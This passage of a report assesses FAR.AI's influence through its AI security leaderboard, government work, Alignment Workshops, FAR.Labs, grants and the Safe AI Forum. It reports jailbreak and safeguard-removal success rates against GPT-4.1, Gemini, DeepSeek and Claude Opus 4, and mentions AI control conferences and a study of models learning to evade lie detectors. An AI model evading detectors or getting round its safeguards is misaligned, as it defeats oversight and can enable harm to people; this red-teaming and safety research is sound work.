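FAR.AI plans to update the ranking as new models come out, which will make its influence easier to judge. If Google and SpaceXAI improve quickly after years of weak results, public pressure will be a plausible reason. But the first report shows why a single improvement is limited evidence. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biological jailbreaks that the expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other four areas, and SpaceXAI had released it before FAR.AI published the ranking.

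### Weaknesses that stayed open

Other tests show that publishing a weakness is often not enough to get it fixed. In 2024 FAR.AI removed GPT-4o's safeguards with a small amount of extra training. When it tried the method on newer models in 2025, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all scored close to 100% for harmful answers. FAR.AI says OpenAI and Google made fixes in response to other findings, so they may have found this problem harder to solve or less urgent.

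The Chinese developer DeepSeek seems to have left an even simpler weakness unfixed. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill could bypass its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of threat. A jailbreak already published for the previous model worked without changes, and DeepSeek could have tested it before release with almost no effort.

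Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and a developer has little control over a copy running on someone else's computer. Davies estimated that downloadable models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. But the published jailbreak also worked through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

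### Governments

So far, the public evidence is mostly that governments have hired and funded FAR.AI. They could do either, or cite its research, without changing any decision.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, chose FAR.AI to lead a group of organisations working on AI risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026. The group's task is to describe how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, to build tests for those risks and to assess leading models.

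This may be FAR.AI's best chance to affect a government's decisions. If the AI Office used one of the tests to judge whether a developer was managing its risks properly, FAR.AI would have helped to decide what the law requires in practice. But the announcement covers only planned work. It shows that the Commission trusts FAR.AI's expertise, but the Commission could still make little use of the tests.

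FAR.AI's relationship with UK AISI is closer. FAR.AI lists the institute among its funders, without giving an amount, and the two have organised events together. They also do research together. Davies co-authored FAR.AI's 2025 study of safeguards made of several filters. In that study, a new attack succeeded on 71% of requests related to catastrophic risks, while conventional attacks failed every time.

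UK AISI evidently values FAR.AI's research, but it has its own team of jailbreak experts and very good access to at least OpenAI's systems. It may have taught FAR.AI as much as it learned from FAR.AI. Neither the funding nor the joint study shows that UK AISI tests models differently because of FAR.AI.

The Minimal Standard could eventually provide clearer evidence of FAR.AI's influence on governments. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments could require the standard for any model they buy, use it to decide which models need the most testing, or refer to it in international agreements. If a government named the standard in a purchasing rule, anyone could trace that decision back to FAR.AI.

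## The events, researchers and organisations that came out of it

FAR.AI also does field-building, which means bringing people, money and organisations into a research field. Its main effort is the Alignment Workshops. According to *Past Events*, FAR.AI's list of its workshops and conferences, the first took place in San Francisco in February 2023. Researchers from leading AI companies and universities co-organised it, so FAR.AI shares credit for starting the series.

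Seven more workshops followed. FAR.AI timed five of them to coincide with major machine learning conferences, when many researchers were already in the city.

| Place | Date | Attendance |
|---|---|---:|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | not listed |
| Santa Cruz, California | 24–25 October 2024 | not listed |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | over 150 |
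| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | over 200 |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | nearly 200 |

Attendance nearly quadrupled between the San Francisco and San Diego workshops. In *AI in 2025* (2025), based on his opening talk in San Diego, Gleave noted that the first workshop came just months after ChatGPT's release and that interest in alignment had exploded since. The workshops may have added to that interest, but they would have grown with the field anyway.

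FAR.AI has held two of the three workshops it planned for 2026. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, it announced another for the San Francisco Bay Area that winter, but its *Events* page lists only two upcoming events, both policy conferences in 2027.

### What happens at the workshops

Participants listen to talks, join discussion groups and arrange private meetings. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) describes the New Orleans programme of 12 main talks, 25 very short ones and a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now works on AI safety. The participants came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. In one talk, Zico Kolter jailbroke GPT-3.5 live.

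Later programmes gave more time to companies' safety practices and to regulation. In San Diego, Anthropic's Sam Bowman went through the company's 60-page report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Safety staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then shared a panel. In London, two officials from the EU AI Office explained how the rules for advanced models would work. The Seoul speakers included researchers from the Chinese company Alibaba and from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, as well as officials from the European, British and Korean bodies that deal with AI safety.

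FAR.AI would need to reach these people to change how companies and governments handle AI risks. But their attendance doesn't show that they changed anything afterwards. Tan writes that the New Orleans workshop was "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", and supports this with the seniority of the participants and their positive feedback. That is weak support for such a large claim, especially as ChatGPT had already been out for a year. FAR.AI's accounts of the San Diego, London and Seoul workshops cover the talks in detail but give no figures on what participants did later.

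The Seoul workshop was off the record by default, according to its event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. This probably makes company researchers more willing to talk about unsolved problems, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to trace an idea back to a conversation there.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of the London workshop, gives a better idea of what a participant can gain. The newcomer was a fellow on ERA:AI, a training programme in Cambridge, studying how to tell whether dangerous knowledge is really gone from a model or only hidden. The fellow scheduled three or four private meetings a day. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who gave feedback on the project as if reviewing a paper. Another participant suggested they might collaborate after the fellowship. These benefits are believable, but the fellow wrote the account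 in the same month as the workshop, too soon to know what would come of them.

A smaller FAR.AI event, held in Berkeley in April 2024, had a more definite result. It brought together scientists who wanted to develop quantitative guarantees that an AI system is safe. FAR.AI says it led to a position paper on the principles of what the scientists called "Guaranteed Safe AI". They had arrived at similar ideas independently before they met, so some of them would probably have published those ideas anyway. The workshop's likely contribution was getting them to agree on a common account, perhaps sooner than they would have otherwise.

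Another possible result is Resolution, an organisation that hopes to use formal theory to make automated safety research more reliable. Jesse Hoogland launched it at the Seoul workshop, as FAR.AI reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). FAR.AI gave Hoogland a well-chosen audience but doesn't claim to have helped set up Resolution.

FAR.AI runs many of its specialised events with partners. It co-hosted two conferences on AI control, the study of how to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. The first was in London in 2025, with UK AISI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much of the early work on the subject. The second, held with Redwood in Berkeley in April 2026, had about 200 participants. FAR.AI helped this community meet, but Redwood has a better claim to having created it.

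### Conferences for policymakers

In May 2025 FAR.AI began a separate conference series in Washington, DC, called Technical Innovations for AI Policy. It organised the first one with three think tanks: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation. More than 150 researchers, policymakers and other experts attended. They discussed topics such as export controls on computer chips, safety testing and the power supply for data centres.

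The speakers included Bill Foster, a member of Congress, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. FAR.AI afterwards highlighted proposals including Foster's legislation to require chips to verify their location, which would make smuggling harder, and New York's RAISE Act, which would require safety plans from leading AI developers. Neither proposal came from the conference, but the event gave legislators a chance to explain their bills to technical experts and hear objections. This could have improved the details, though FAR.AI does not point to any change in either bill.

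More than 200 people attended the second conference, in March 2026. FAR.AI plans to hold a third in Washington in April 2027, after a first European edition in Brussels that February. The Brussels conference comes six months after the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers, when officials will be deciding how to use them in practice. Independent technical advice could be unusually useful then.

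FAR.AI has also tried to reach journalists and diplomats. In November 2025 it ran a half-day workshop on advanced AI with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In September 2026 it brought together UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts in New York, alongside the UN General Assembly, to discuss radicalisation and weapons risks.

### FAR.Labs

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, its shared office in Berkeley, in March 2023. That October, Ben Goldhaber invited applications in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, which reported about 30 members. By December, membership had risen to about 40.

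Most members came from four organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* lists FAR.AI and two others as users of the space: AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, and MATS, which trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. Several independent researchers also worked there. AI Impacts and MATS were older than FAR.Labs, so FAR.AI can't take credit for their existence, and they could probably have rented desks elsewhere. FAR.Labs helped by making it easy for their staff to talk to one another and to visitors.

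FAR.Labs still accepts members and visitors. According to *Programs*, FAR.AI's description of its support for other researchers, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer-term members pay fees that cover operating costs. The office provides lunch and dinner, meeting rooms and an event space for 50 people. *Programs* does not give the current number of members. Members' willingness to pay the fees is modest evidence that they find the office useful, since they could work elsewhere.

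FAR.Labs also hosts a weekly seminar, which FAR.AI streams online. Speakers in early 2025 included Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks against AI systems, and Rob Reich, who had worked at the US government's AI safety institute. *FAR.AI 2025 Q1* reports that in the same period the office hosted a workshop with GovAI, an AI governance research centre, on auditing AI systems, and a social event for about 35 women in AI safety.

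### Grants and fellowships

FAR.AI lists four current grants from the $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it to pass on to other researchers. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is studying how to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, such as those that play chess and Go. Wenbo Guo at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is building automated tests for language models. Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is working on safeguards that are harder to remove or bypass. Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is examining several kinds of attack, including those that use harmful training data or hidden instructions.

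FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated for funding by experts with strong track records, because it has limited capacity to assess proposals, though it plans to invite public applications. Nomination probably helps FAR.AI avoid weak projects, but also favours people with good connections, who are more likely to find money elsewhere. FAR.AI doesn't give the size of the four grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $12 million it has committed to them.

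FAR.AI announced a paid, full-time fellowship lasting three to six months, open to people anywhere in the world. Each fellow would work on one research project and might then get a permanent job. FAR.AI expected to launch the fellowship in late January 2026, but its *Programs* page covers only FAR.Labs and the grants, so it is unclear whether the fellowship began on time or how many people have taken part.

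### The Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum, which spun out of FAR.AI, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from AI and agree on joint statements.

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, before the forum existed. Bengio convened it with Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI ran the event with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. In their statement, the scientists called for global action on AI safety research and governance.

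Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the first dialogue, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The forum held the second dialogue in Beijing in March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of AI. The scientists recommended red lines, limits that AI developers should not cross. At the third dialogue, held in Venice that September with the Berggruen Institute, they called AI safety a "global public good" and urged preparation for a possible AI catastrophe. Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also a Turing Award winner, attended both of these dialogues.

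During these years FAR.AI was the forum's fiscal sponsor, a charity that gives a new project a legal home and handles its money. FAR.AI had begun under a similar arrangement. It writes in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that it also gave the forum strategic advice and always meant the sponsorship to be temporary. On 1 May 2025 it announced that the forum had finished moving to its own nonprofit. FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, perhaps because the move took several months.

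The two organisations remain close. Gleave sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity, and Berzins became an adviser. The forum's Isabella Duan moderated a panel on international governance at the Seoul workshop in July 2026.

The forum is the best evidence that FAR.AI's field-building has produced something lasting. FAR.AI did much more than lend its charitable status, since it helped to run the first dialogue and then supported the organisation that took over. But others made essential contributions. Heide had studied Chinese technology policy at several research organisations, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*, and FAR.AI had no such expertise from its own research. The conveners' reputations must also have helped to attract other scientists. FAR.AI deserves a substantial share of the credit for getting the forum started, but much less for what the forum has done since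 the two separated.

FAR.AI also worked with Sage Futures to build AI Digest, a website that helps people without a technical background understand how quickly language models are improving. AI Digest was not a spin-out from FAR.AI.

### Where people went next

Heide is now the Safe AI Forum's executive director, and his career after FAR.AI is the easiest to connect with his work there. The link is weaker for Stefan Heimersheim, who joined FAR.AI's research staff in the third quarter of 2025. He was at Google DeepMind by March 2026, according to the programme in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). He presented the study of how models learn to evade lie detectors at that workshop. He had spent at most about eight months at FAR.AI, so Google DeepMind probably hired him largely for skills he had before joining FAR.AI.

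According to Longterm Wiki, Goldhaber directed FAR.Labs from mid-2023 to early 2025 and then became projects lead at the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations. The wiki also lists FAR.AI among the former employers of Josh Jacobson, the foundation's chief operating officer since August 2023. These details need confirmation, because the wiki gives the wrong founder and founding year for FAR.AI.

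Other researchers stayed at FAR.AI or joined it. Kellin Pelrine had already worked on the KataGo research when FAR.AI hired him as a research scientist in the first half of 2025, and he was still there in July 2026. Ian McKenzie was a research engineer at FAR.AI when he bypassed Claude Opus 4's protections on its release day in 2025. A list of alumni leaves out the experienced researchers FAR.AI keeps, though keeping them may help the field as much as sending them to other organisations.

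Even a complete list of successful alumni would be weak evidence of FAR.AI's effect, because FAR.AI chooses people who are already likely to do well. The newcomer at the London workshop had been accepted by ERA:AI, which takes fewer than 1% of applicants, and then by FAR.AI, which invited about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop. Someone with that record has a good chance of a research career even without the two-day workshop. The same problem applies to the grants, which go to people whom experts already admire, and to FAR.AI's four original leaders, who were already active researchers.

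FAR.AI could get better evidence from its own applications. People who applied for the London workshop had to describe their goals and say whom they hoped to meet. A year later, FAR.AI could ask both the attendees and the applicants who narrowly missed an invitation about new collaborations, papers and jobs. If the two groups had been similar beforehand, a large difference would probably be due to the workshop. Choosing by lottery among equally promising applicants would make the comparison fairer.

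A comparison like this could overlook rare but important results. If one conversation in a thousand leads to a new organisation, a survey of a few hundred people will probably miss it. Detailed accounts from the people involved would be more useful, especially if they had written down their plans beforehand. Heide and McGurk, for example, could say whether they would have started the Safe AI Forum without FAR.AI, and how much longer it would have taken.
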